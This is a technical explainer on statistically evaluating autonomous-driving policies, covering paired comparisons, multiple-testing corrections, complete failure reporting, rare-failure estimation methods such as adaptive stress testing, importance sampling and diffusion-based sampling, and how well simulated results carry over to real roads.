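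In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that helps a planner use evidence from earlier camera frames, for example about a waiting pedestrian. They added it to BridgeDrive and trained three policies with the method and three with a simpler control version. All six drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

| Training seed | Successes with MOVER | Successes with the control | Difference |
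|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 196 | +2 |
| 1 | 195 | 194 | +1 |
| 2 | 200 | 195 | +5 |

The average gain is 2.67 routes, or 1.21 percentage points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.94 points, and because there are only three, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore 1.21 ± 4.30 × 0.94/√3, or −1.13 to 3.55 points. The 1,320 drives behind the table do not narrow it much, because the comparison uses only three pairs of policies.

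MOVER did better in all three pairs, but this is weak evidence. If the method made no difference, all three differences would still have the same sign with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25. At least six pairs would have to agree to bring this probability below 0.05. Li and colleagues rightly describe the gain as consistent in direction but not statistically resolved.

Their results provide even less evidence about safety. For the first MOVER policy, they list 22 unsuccessful routes. Nine of these had a vehicle collision, and two ended in a runtime termination, which they list separately from driving infractions. They have no such counts for the control policies, so they rightly do not claim that MOVER made driving safer.

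Using the same random seed for two purposes can create an apparent effect that isn't real. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a study of how to recognise individual driving styles, the same seed controlled both the training and the choice of test drives. With one seed, a model seemed to predict the data better by 1.16 nats. When the researchers fixed the test drives and repeated the training with that seed, the gain fell to 0.07 nats. They now keep the test set constant and use seeds only for training.

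Using a single evaluation seed causes a similar difficulty. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests whether driving policies follow written instructions, including different wordings of the same instruction. The paper acknowledges that with one seed, a changed outcome could come from the new wording or from ordinary variation between runs.

### Comparing two policies on the same trials

Some routes are hard for every policy. If two policies drive different routes, one may get harder routes by chance, which can hide a real difference between the policies or create a false one. Comparing them trial by trial on the same routes and traffic seeds is therefore better. Mallak and Maalouf did this with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar trials for every configuration.

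Trials in which both policies are safe, or both unsafe, don't show which is safer. The evidence comes from trials in which only one of them is unsafe. Suppose an old version of a policy is unsafe in 20 of 200 trials and a new version in 12. These totals fit many different patterns, including these two:

| Both versions unsafe | Only the old version unsafe | Only the new version unsafe | Chance of a split at least this uneven if neither is safer |
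|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 18% |

In the top row, the new version fixes nine unsafe trials and causes one, which is good evidence of an improvement. In the bottom row, it fixes 18 but causes ten, which could easily be luck. The ten new unsafe trials would also be worth examining closely, whatever the total. Readers can't tell these cases apart using only the two failure rates, so evaluators should publish results by trial, or at least the number of trials in which only one policy was unsafe. The percentages assume one trial per route. If routes are repeated, evaluators should resample whole routes and keep the two policies' results for each route together.

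Testing many measures creates another problem. If two policies are equally good and an evaluator compares them on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one difference passes the usual 5% test is 64%. Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the results from least to most likely to be luck. With 20 tests, the strongest result must have a p-value below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really none.)

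In MOVER, Li and colleagues calculated four intervals, for two measures against two control methods. Only the interval for the gain in success rate over ordinary further training excluded zero. The gain was 1.67 points, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.97 and a p-value of about 0.03. That would be significant as a single test, but with four tests Holm's correction requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less.

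The correction works only if it covers every test the researchers ran. Zhu and colleagues applied it to groups of 24 to 42 tests and counted every test in a group, even when their tables showed only some of the results. Dropping the uninteresting tests afterwards would have made the remaining results look stronger than they were.

Corrections reduce false alarms, but they also make real harm easier to miss. A rise in collisions that isn't statistically significant after correction may still be real, particularly when collisions are rare. Li and colleagues also tested MOVER's plans against recorded drives, and predicted collisions fell from 29 to 18 (38%) among 15,357 checks. This difference would have a p-value of 0.14 even if all the checks were independent. They weren't, since each recorded moment supplied three checks, at one, two and three seconds ahead, and moments from the same scene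 resemble each other.

The p-value would be the same if the count had risen from 18 to 29. An evaluator who wrote "no significant change in collisions" would then hide a possible increase of more than half. The interval is more useful than the significance result because it shows how large an increase is consistent with the data.

### A full report on 200 trials

Suppose developers test two policies, A and B, on the same 200 unfamiliar trials. The full result is the number of trials with each of the four outcomes:

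| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 150 | 130 |
| Arrival with an unsafe event | 30 | 6 |
| Safe non-arrival | 4 | 60 |
| Non-arrival with an unsafe event | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Everyone can calculate the usual rates from these counts. The intervals are Wilson intervals.

| Rate | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 90% (85.1–93.4%) | 68% (61.2–74.1%) | A |
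| Safe arrival | 75% (68.6–80.5%) | 65% (58.2–71.3%) | A |
| Unsafe trials | 23% (17.7–29.3%) | 5% (2.7–9.0%) | B |

A leads B by 22 points on completion. A strict success rate narrows that lead to 10 points but still ranks A first, because it counts B's 60 safe stops as failures, just like crashes. The safety function ranks B first because A is unsafe more than four times as often.

In real tests, ranking policies by successes can give a different order than ranking them by collisions. On the 228 routes in *WZPlanner*, SimLingo had the most successes (87, compared with 76 for BF++ with lidar), but it also had more collisions than BF++ with lidar (71, compared with 47).

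Because A and B drove the same trials, the report should give the paired counts of trials in which both were unsafe (8), only A was unsafe (38) and only B was unsafe (2). A's unsafe-trial rate is 18 percentage points higher than B's, with an interval of about 12 to 24, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

All these intervals assume 200 different routes. If the test had 50 routes with four traffic seeds each, and outcomes on the same route had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 trials would give only as much information as 80 independent trials. The interval for A's unsafe-trial rate would widen to 15.1–33.3% and B's to 2.0–12.2%. B would still be clearly safer, but its true rate could be as high as about one in eight.

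The test also contains five kinds of change, with 40 trials of each, and the overall rates hide large differences between them.

| Change from training | A: unsafe trials | B: unsafe trials | B: safe non-arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New town | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Snow at night | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Blocked road that reopens after a minute | 17 | 0 | 26 |
| Other drivers behave differently | 6 | 1 | 6 |

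B's overall rate of 5% comes almost entirely from unfamiliar obstacles, where it is unsafe in 20% of trials (10.5–34.8%). For a developer who expects many such obstacles on the road, that figure is more useful for planning than the average. However, the measured rate for the worst of five categories tends to be somewhat higher than the true rate, because a category can rank worst partly by chance. A new set of obstacle trials would give a less biased estimate.

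Finally, the report should compare these results with familiar trials. Suppose A was unsafe in 20 of 200 familiar trials and B in 2.

| Policy | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 23% | 13 points | 2.3 times |
| B | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 times |

B is much safer than A in both settings, but someone who read only the relative rise would conclude that B generalises worse. B's ratio is also very uncertain because it depends on just two failures in the familiar setting. Even if the trials are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 22.

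### What B's 60 safe stops cost

B has 36 fewer unsafe trials than A, but it also has 20 fewer safe arrivals and 56 more trials in which the car stops safely and never arrives. That is about three extra stops for every two unsafe trials avoided.

Simulated trials usually end too soon after these stops to show much of their effect on other people. The CARLA Leaderboard ends a trial after three minutes without action. If 300 cars an hour arrive behind the stopped car and none can pass, 15 cars arrive in those three minutes and wait an average of 90 seconds each. For 60 stops, the total delay is 22.5 vehicle-hours.

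On a road, the car would stay there until someone moved it. If that took 20 minutes, 100 cars would be waiting behind each stopped car, and the total delay would be about 1,000 vehicle-hours, not counting the time the queues need to clear. The stop would last less than seven times as long but cause 44 times the delay, because both the number of waiting cars and the average wait increase.

A stopped car delays traffic and also endangers the drivers behind, who may hit it or pull into the oncoming lane to get past. Even a safety function that covers these dangers can't count anything that would have happened after the trial ended. A's crashes would also block roads, so the comparison should include the traffic behind both policies' cars.

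Some stops are also better than others. Waiting is right while a road is blocked, but in 26 trials B was still stopped after the road had reopened. The log should therefore record where the car stopped, for how long, how many vehicles were behind it and whether it could have continued safely.

Readers can then apply their own values. Count a safe arrival as +1, a safe non-arrival as −s and an unsafe trial as −c. B is better than A if

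36c > 20 + 56s

If a safe stop carries no penalty, B is better whenever c is above 0.56. If a stop is as bad as a safe arrival is good (s = 1), B is better only when c is above 2.1. Almost anyone would set c far higher than 2.1 for collisions with pedestrians, but some people might not for scraped bumpers. The calculation treats all unsafe trials as equally serious, so a report that separates them by severity helps readers make a better choice.

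### Checklist for a published failure rate

- Give the exact version of the policy, the simulator, the benchmark's scoring rules and the controller that follows the policy's plans. *WZPlanner* even published part of a digital fingerprint of the policy files it tested.
- Explain how the test set was chosen, who chose it, and whether anyone used its results to select or adjust the policy.
- List the ways in which the test situations differ from training, with the number of trials and of different routes for each.
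- Publish the counts for all four outcomes, with the safety function that defines an unsafe event and separate counts for serious ones.
- State the denominator. Add the distance driven and the numbers of hazards scheduled and met.
- Give an interval for every rate, and say whether it treats trials, routes, driving logs or training runs as independent.
- Report training seeds and traffic seeds separately.
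- For comparisons, give the number of trials in which only one policy was unsafe, and the number of tests run, including those not shown.
- List every excluded or repeated run by policy and reason, and show how far the missing runs could change the result.
- Report the worst category with its own count and interval.
- Give the familiar and unfamiliar rates themselves, the difference in percentage points and the ratio.

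## How are failures too rare for ordinary trials found and counted?

Two hundred trials are enough to distinguish a policy that is unsafe in 5% of drives from one that is unsafe in 23%. But a policy good enough to release might fail only once in 100,000 drives, and 200 ordinary trials would then almost certainly contain no failure.

If the true failure rate p is small, the standard error of a rate measured in n trials is about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

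relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

Estimating the failure rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Since n trials produce np failures on average, collecting 100 takes about 100/p trials, or 100 million if the failure rate is one in a million.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues ran plain random trials on this scale. They simulated an ego vehicle crossing a four-way intersection while one other car approached. Random errors in the ego vehicle's measurements of the other car sometimes led to a collision. The trials took three weeks on a computing cluster.

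| The other car's road | Trials | Failures | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (the same as the ego vehicle's) | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| North (opposite) | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 757 |

This was practical because the simulation was very simple, with two cars following a standard formula for 23 steps. Estimating the rarest case with a 10% error takes 69 million trials. If each trial were a 90-second CARLA drive running in real time, one machine would need almost 200 years.

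### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure under a model of traffic or sensor errors. Failure probability estimation measures how often failures of any kind would occur under that model, which certification requires.

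A developer can fix a bug after seeing one failing drive, but that drive may depend on a coincidence that no real car will ever meet. Finding the most likely failure reveals little about the total probability of failure, because thousands of slightly less likely failures may together contribute more to it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating this probability can also serve the other two purposes, finding a failure and finding the most likely one. An evaluator who has mapped where the failures lie has already found some and can pick out the most likely.

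The methods below treat the policy as a black box, so the evaluator changes the situations the policy faces and observes what it does. The methods need a traffic model p(x), which gives the probability of each situation x. A situation can be an arrangement of cars, a pedestrian's path or a sequence of sensor errors.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to steer the policy's surroundings towards a likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that runs at every time step:

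1. The learner chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the policy respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and reports whether a failure has occurred.
4. The learner receives a reward based on both.

The reward is usually the logarithm of the likelihood, with a large penalty if the trial ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among sequences that cause a crash, the most probable one has the highest total reward.

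Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The learner loses 4²/2 = 8 points for a single 4-metre error, but only 2 points for four 1-metre errors, at half a point each. If either would cause a crash, the learner scores higher with the four small errors, which are about 400 times (e⁶) as likely.

Adaptive stress testing came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The method found several kinds of near-collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the earlier tree-search technique, and did so more efficiently.

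The main weakness of testers based on reinforcement learning is repetition. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, note that these testers tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and cover the rest poorly. Nearly all of a trained tester's trials may end in a crash, but that rate measures how well the tester has learned to cause crashes.

### Importance sampling

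Importance sampling also makes dangerous situations more common, but it corrects for this afterwards. The evaluator draws situations from a test distribution q(x) instead of the traffic model p(x), and counts each failure with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing trials' weights divided by the total number of trials. The weights correct the estimate because multiplying a situation's probability in the test, q(x), by its weight, p(x)/q(x), gives its probability in traffic, p(x).

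Suppose other cars cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, and 1 in 1,000 cut-ins leaves a dangerously short gap. The policy crashes in 10% of those and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. The evaluator runs 1,000 trials and gives half of them a short gap.

| Cut-in | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
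| Short gap | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50 of 500 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary gap | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is 1 in 10,000, which is correct, even though 5% of the test trials ended in a crash. About 1,900 such trials give a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need a million for the same precision.

In the cut-in example, the evaluator knew which cut-ins were dangerous. In 2023, a team led from the University of Michigan published a method in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning, that trains simulated traffic to find the dangerous moments. Ordinary training works poorly for this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. According to Mcity, the university's vehicle-testing centre, the team removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. The team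 then tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and weighted the results to match ordinary driving. It claimed that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

Large speed-ups are plausible when failures are rare. In the cut-in example, the factor is about 500, and it would be about 5,000 if short gaps were ten times as rare. But this factor describes only the reduction in testing effort under a given traffic model. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Liu and Feng had both worked on the *Nature* study, but their *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) still described rare events as a significant challenge.

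### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't require the evaluator to know in advance which situations are dangerous. It needs only a measure of how close each trial came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the cars. It then breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

P(collision) = P(under 3 m) × P(under 1 m, given under 3 m) × P(collision, given under 1 m)

The evaluator runs 1,000 ordinary trials and picks out the 10% in which the cars come closest to each other, here within 3 metres. It makes small random changes to those 100 situations to produce new ones, until the group has 1,000 trials. It keeps a change only if the cars still come within 3 metres, and it accepts changes at rates that preserve how common the situations are, relative to each other, in the traffic model. The closest 10% of this group set the next threshold, at 1 metre, and the evaluator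 builds a third group of 1,000 trials in the same way. If 200 of those end in a collision, the estimated probability of a collision in an ordinary trial is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

*Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) gives the general formula for the failure probability, p₀^(j−1) × N_F/N, where p₀ is the share kept each time, j is the number of groups, and N_F is the number of failures among the N trials in the last group.

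Six groups of 1,000 trials would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 1.45 in a million, but each group adds error, so the relative error would be at least 23%. It would probably be higher, because trials made by modifying earlier ones are not independent. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 30,000 trials, still far fewer than the 69 million ordinary trials needed for the same precision.

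Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, discussed testing methods with 21 practitioners at a long-established car manufacturer. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a driving scenario was a key limitation.

The method also fails if near misses don't lead towards the real failures. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, two policies reacted correctly to deer more often than to crocodiles. If a policy stops well short of every deer, those trials don't show that it would hit a crocodile, so a search that keeps only the trials closest to a collision could discard the ones that would lead it to that failure.

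### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A diffusion model is a neural network, best known for generating images, that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one to generate sequences of sensor errors that cause collisions at their intersection.

Training starts with random error sequences from the assumed sensor model. The researchers simulate a drive with each sequence, select the 10% that bring the cars closest together and train the network on those. The network then generates new sequences, and the cycle repeats with a stricter distance threshold until the threshold stops changing or reaches the point of collision. Training took between 16 and 90 hours per road on one graphics card for the four roads tested.

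| The other car's road | True failure rate | Collisions among generated drives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 0.80 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 0.78 |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 0.90 |

Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in the true failures the generated ones reproduce. On every road, the diffusion model had better coverage than the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the most dangerous trials. The cross-entropy method generated no failures on the south road.

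The table also shows why the collision share can't be used as a failure rate. The share is highest on the road where failures are rarest and lowest on the road where they are most common. On the south road, the model made collisions about 147,000 times as frequent as in plain trials, compared with six times on the north road.

Coverage was only 0.43 on the west road, so the model reproduced less than half of the variety of true failures there. Coverage could be measured because plain sampling had found 1,083 true failures to compare against. An evaluator who uses a diffusion model because plain sampling takes too much computation can't make this comparison.

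### The trial on a commercial truck planner

Most earlier tests of these methods used simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). Three of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, an autonomous-trucking company that also supported the study.

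In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the test software adds an error to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The assumed errors grow with distance, and at 50 metres ahead their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

| Method | Training trials | Test trials | Test trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
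| Plain random sampling | none | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% |

Plain sampling ran the commercial planner for 26 hours without a collision. It was adequate for a weaker driver, a standard car-following formula, which crashed in 40.1% of its trials. Adaptive stress testing and diffusion both found collisions for the commercial planner that plain sampling had missed. Excluding training, computing cost about 2 cents per collision for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for diffusion.

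The diffusion model produced only nine collisions, but they are probably more useful to developers because they came from much more likely errors. Their average log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, though these totals also depend on how long each drive lasted. Adaptive stress testing is intended to find likely failures, so this is a poor result for it.

The reward settings are one possible explanation. In short tuning runs, cutting the basic penalty for finishing without a collision from 10,000 to 500 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 45%, but the errors that caused the collisions were much more likely ones. The main experiment used a penalty of 5,000. A penalty that large can lead a learner to cause a crash by almost any means instead of searching for the most likely failure.

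Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine diffusion collisions. Avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck could not do, so they counted only the other five as planner failures. Ten further drives were near misses. The researchers grouped the failures from adaptive stress testing into three typical error patterns, and each pattern caused collisions again in every scenario they tried.

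The study's planner selects paths with a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them, so these results don't show how well the search would work on a learned policy. Many learned policies go directly from camera images to a plan and have no separate position estimate to disturb, so an evaluator would have to alter the images or the behaviour of other road users.

### Weighting hard cases back to traffic

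The truck planner crashed in 94.6% of one set of trials, 3.1% of another and none of the 2,000 in a third. None of these figures is its failure rate in traffic. By the 3/n rule, the third set suggests that the rate under the assumed errors is below about 0.15%, but it could be a million times lower, and Warner and colleagues don't estimate it.

To turn the result of a hard test into a rate, an evaluator has to know how common each case is in traffic. The last section's policies A and B drove 40 trials in each of five kinds of unfamiliar environment. Suppose the kinds occur on the road in these (invented) proportions:

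| Change from training | Share of test | Share of unfamiliar driving | Weight | A: unsafe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New town | 20% | 60% | 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Snow at night | 20% | 20% | 1 | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 30% | 20% |
| Blocked road that reopens | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 42.5% | 0% |
| Other drivers behave differently | 20% | 18% | 0.9 | 15% | 2.5% |
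| **Overall, as tested** | | | | 23% | 5% |
| **Overall, weighted back** | | | | 12.9% | 1.15% |

Weighting cuts A's rate by almost half and B's by more than three quarters. It also changes which trials matter most. B had no unsafe trials in new towns, but with only 40 trials there, its true rate could still be about 7.5%. New towns make up 60% of the driving, so that alone could add 4.5 percentage points to B's overall rate. An evaluator with time for more trials should therefore run them in new towns rather than on the obstacles.

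*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard for adding up failures from easy, hard and unmanageable cases without explaining how common those cases are on real roads. The same caution applies to *Fail2Drive*. PlanT 2.0 failed 42% of its changed routes, but this doesn't mean it would fail 42% of drives on unfamiliar roads. A set of hard cases is still useful for comparing policies and finding faults, even without data on how often those cases occur in traffic.

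### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights are accurate only if the traffic model is. If 1 in 500 cut-ins has a short gap, rather than the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate in the earlier example is twice the estimate, and running more trials won't reveal the mistake. The evaluator can at least recalculate the weights under several plausible traffic models, without rerunning the trials, and publish the resulting range of failure rates.

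Warner and colleagues treat their model as an upper limit on sensor error, which avoids the need to measure real errors. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification will make smaller errors than those in the test, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. This is reasonable for the size of the errors but less so for how they vary over time. The assumed errors vary randomly from one moment to the next, whereas a real sensor might place a car half a metre too far left for three seconds, and a small persistent error like this could do more harm than larger ones that cancel out.

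### Missed failures and unstable weights

A search can also miss a whole type of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried one diffusion model for all four roads of the intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were so much more common that they dominated the training data, and the model missed failures on the other roads. They then trained a separate model for each road, which solves the problem when the evaluator already knows the types of failure.

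Importance sampling can miss failures and still give an estimate that looks precise. Suppose the policy in the cut-in example also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins. Its true failure rate is then about 2 in 10,000. In 95% of tests, none of the 500 ordinary trials ends in a crash, and the estimates from those tests average 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In nearly all the others, one ordinary trial ends in a crash. That crash has 999 times the weight of a short-gap crash, so the estimate jumps to about 21 in 10,000.

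The average over many such tests is correct, but an evaluator runs only one. The usual confidence interval doesn't help, because it is calculated from the observed results and is narrow whenever the heavily weighted crash is missing from them.

The standard precaution is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the trials from ordinary traffic. If a share α of the trials comes from the dangerous cases and the rest from the traffic model, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The half-and-half test is almost exactly such a mixture, with a limit of 2. If only 1% of its trials had been ordinary, a single crash in an ordinary case would have had a weight of 99.9 and raised the estimate to about 10%.

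### Unfair and repeated failures

Li and colleagues also object that many methods create situations no driver could handle. In a manual analysis of 192 crashes generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, other cars were responsible for 151. In another method, the other cars drove at constant speed from random starting points and caused all 1,109 accidents. Li and colleagues propose using the tested car's braking and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situation it can still manage. The practitioners Song and colleagues consulted considered a method of this kind highly valuable.

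Search tools also find the same failure repeatedly. Of 330 scenarios from a tool called DoppelTest, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

How much this matters depends on the task. A developer who wants a list of faults has only four to list, rather than 52. An evaluator estimating the probability of failure can count repeats if they know how likely each trial was, because a fault that covers many situations will cause more crashes. Unavoidable crashes also count toward the total crash rate, weighted by how likely they are, but not toward the policy's own mistakes.

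The most serious part of the critique is that testing only the hardest cases assumes a car that passes them will also pass easier versions. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems for this and a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. They conclude that current methods can't give strong enough guarantees for such systems. Sampling some ordinary cases alongside the hard ones partly solves the problem, because it tests easier cases directly.

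### Guarantees from a limited number of trials

Binomial intervals don't apply to weighted results, because trials no longer count as simply 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit that holds for any number of trials N if the weights have a known maximum W:

upper limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

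V is the variance of the weighted results, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The researchers tried it on a cruise-control system that failed in 0.845% of cases and a simulated drone that failed in 1.37%. For cruise control, the limit approached the true rate much faster than a plain binomial limit. For the drone, a million trials gave a limit of 1.38%, against 1.43% with plain sampling. The gain was small partly because the region they had marked as dangerous did not include all the failures.

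Neither system's failures were rare. When failures are rare, the last term of the formula keeps the upper limit far above the estimate. In the cut-in test with 1,000 trials, the estimate is 0.01%, but the 95% upper limit is 1.7%. A thousand plain trials without a crash would give an upper limit of 0.3%. Even with no failures and the smallest possible weights, the formula can't give an upper limit below about 8.6/N for N trials, compared with 3/N for plain sampling. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million weighted trials, or 3 million plain ones without a failure.

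A better formula could narrow that difference. But if failures might occur in any ordinary-looking situation, an evaluator would still have to sample millions of ordinary drives to rule out a hidden type of failure that affects one drive in a million. Any guarantee from fewer trials has to rest on an assumption about where failures cannot happen, for example that the car never crashes when nothing is within 100 metres of it.

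## What does a simulated failure rate say about the road?

Simulated trials show how often a policy fails in a simulator. People who have to share the road with it need a different figure:

road failure rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs × how often the car fails in it)

A simulator can be wrong about both how often the car fails in a given situation and how often that situation occurs. Whether the car fails depends on what its sensors pick up, how it brakes and steers, and how other road users react. How often the situation occurs depends on real traffic, which the test designer has to estimate. An error in any of these four can make a policy look safer or less safe than it is.

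### How small errors change the result

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 24 metres ahead. The car responds after half a second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops 2.4 metres short of the pedestrian.

Now suppose the simulator doesn't model glare, but low sun on a real road delays detection by 0.3 seconds. The real car travels another 4.5 metres before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at 5.7 metres per second. Unrealistic images can also make a policy look worse than it is. A simulator that builds its camera views from recordings may distort them when the car leaves the recorded path, and the policy may brake for a smear that no real camera would show.

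Errors in vehicle dynamics can do the same. If visibility is good but the road is wet and the tyres limit braking to 6 metres per second squared, the real car hits the pedestrian at 5.2 metres per second. If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, the policy fails trials it would pass on the road. Li and colleagues warn that some autopilots have unrealistic acceleration rates or limited speed ranges, which can lead testers to wrong conclusions about how they handle critical situations. Changing the software that turns plans into motion also reversed the gains of three policies on NAVSIM scenes.

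Recorded traffic can't brake for the ego vehicle, so it usually makes a policy look worse, but it can also hide danger. Wang and colleagues give the example of a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car. The recorded car continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve into someone else. Simulated drivers who always give way would make an aggressive policy look even better.

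A simulator can reproduce each situation perfectly and still give the wrong overall failure rate if situations don't occur as often as they do on the road. Bench2Drive packs hazards close together, so its failure rate is far too high for an ordinary drive. If a policy mishandles school buses, a test without them gives a rate that is too low. Rare-event estimates likewise depend on how often the traffic model produces each situation.

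### How well does one benchmark predict another?

Researchers can check with little effort whether results from one simulation hold in another. In a May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 policies. Eight had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of these policies had a different order on the two benchmarks.

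This is much better than the older method of measuring how far a plan strays from the human driver's recorded path. Across seven policies, the older method's results had a correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, where a perfect predictor would give −1. With so few policies, chance could easily produce a value like that.

The product of just three NAVSIM terms (avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and making progress) predicted the ranking as well as the full score did. The time-to-collision and comfort terms added nothing, probably because the eight policies hardly differed on them. Wang and colleagues say this should be rechecked as policies become more varied.

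With eight policies, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. For collision avoidance alone, where the correlation was 0.45, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship. Most of the Bench2Drive scores come from single runs, and the same policy's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The policies also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which found that open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures well within one family of networks but not across families.

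A bigger limitation for safety is that the study compares NAVSIM's collision term with Bench2Drive's driving score, which mixes collisions with progress and other infractions. It doesn't test whether policies that collide more often in NAVSIM also collide more often in Bench2Drive. Neither benchmark involves a real car, so even a correlation of 1 could mean that both simulators have the same errors.

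### Matching simulated trials with track trials

A more direct check is to run the same software through the same staged situations in the simulator and on a test track. The results have to be matched trial by trial, because two overall rates can agree for the wrong reasons. Suppose 200 situations give these (invented) results:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 12 | 8 |
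| Safe in simulation | 6 | 174 |

The simulator's unsafe-trial rate (10%) is close to the track's (9%) because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It missed six of the 18 unsafe track drives, or a third, and raised eight false alarms. With so few failures, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 16% to 56%.

The six missed drives deserve the most attention, because a developer who trusted the simulator would never have looked at them. The eight false alarms mostly waste time, although trying to fix them may make the real car needlessly cautious.

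Track tests are also limited, because testers use dummies instead of children, keep speeds low enough to protect people and equipment, and can stage only a small part of what happens in a city. One compromise is to drive a real car on a track among simulated traffic, as the University of Michigan team did. The car's brakes and tyres are real, but a model still generates the other drivers' reactions.

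### A simulated human as the standard

Companies also use simulation to ask whether a person would have done better. Waymo (2026) describes Reference Driver (ReD), a model of a "careful, competent human driver" that it uses to assess how well its own system, the Waymo Driver, avoids crashes. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, mainly predicts when an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger would react. ReD also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both.

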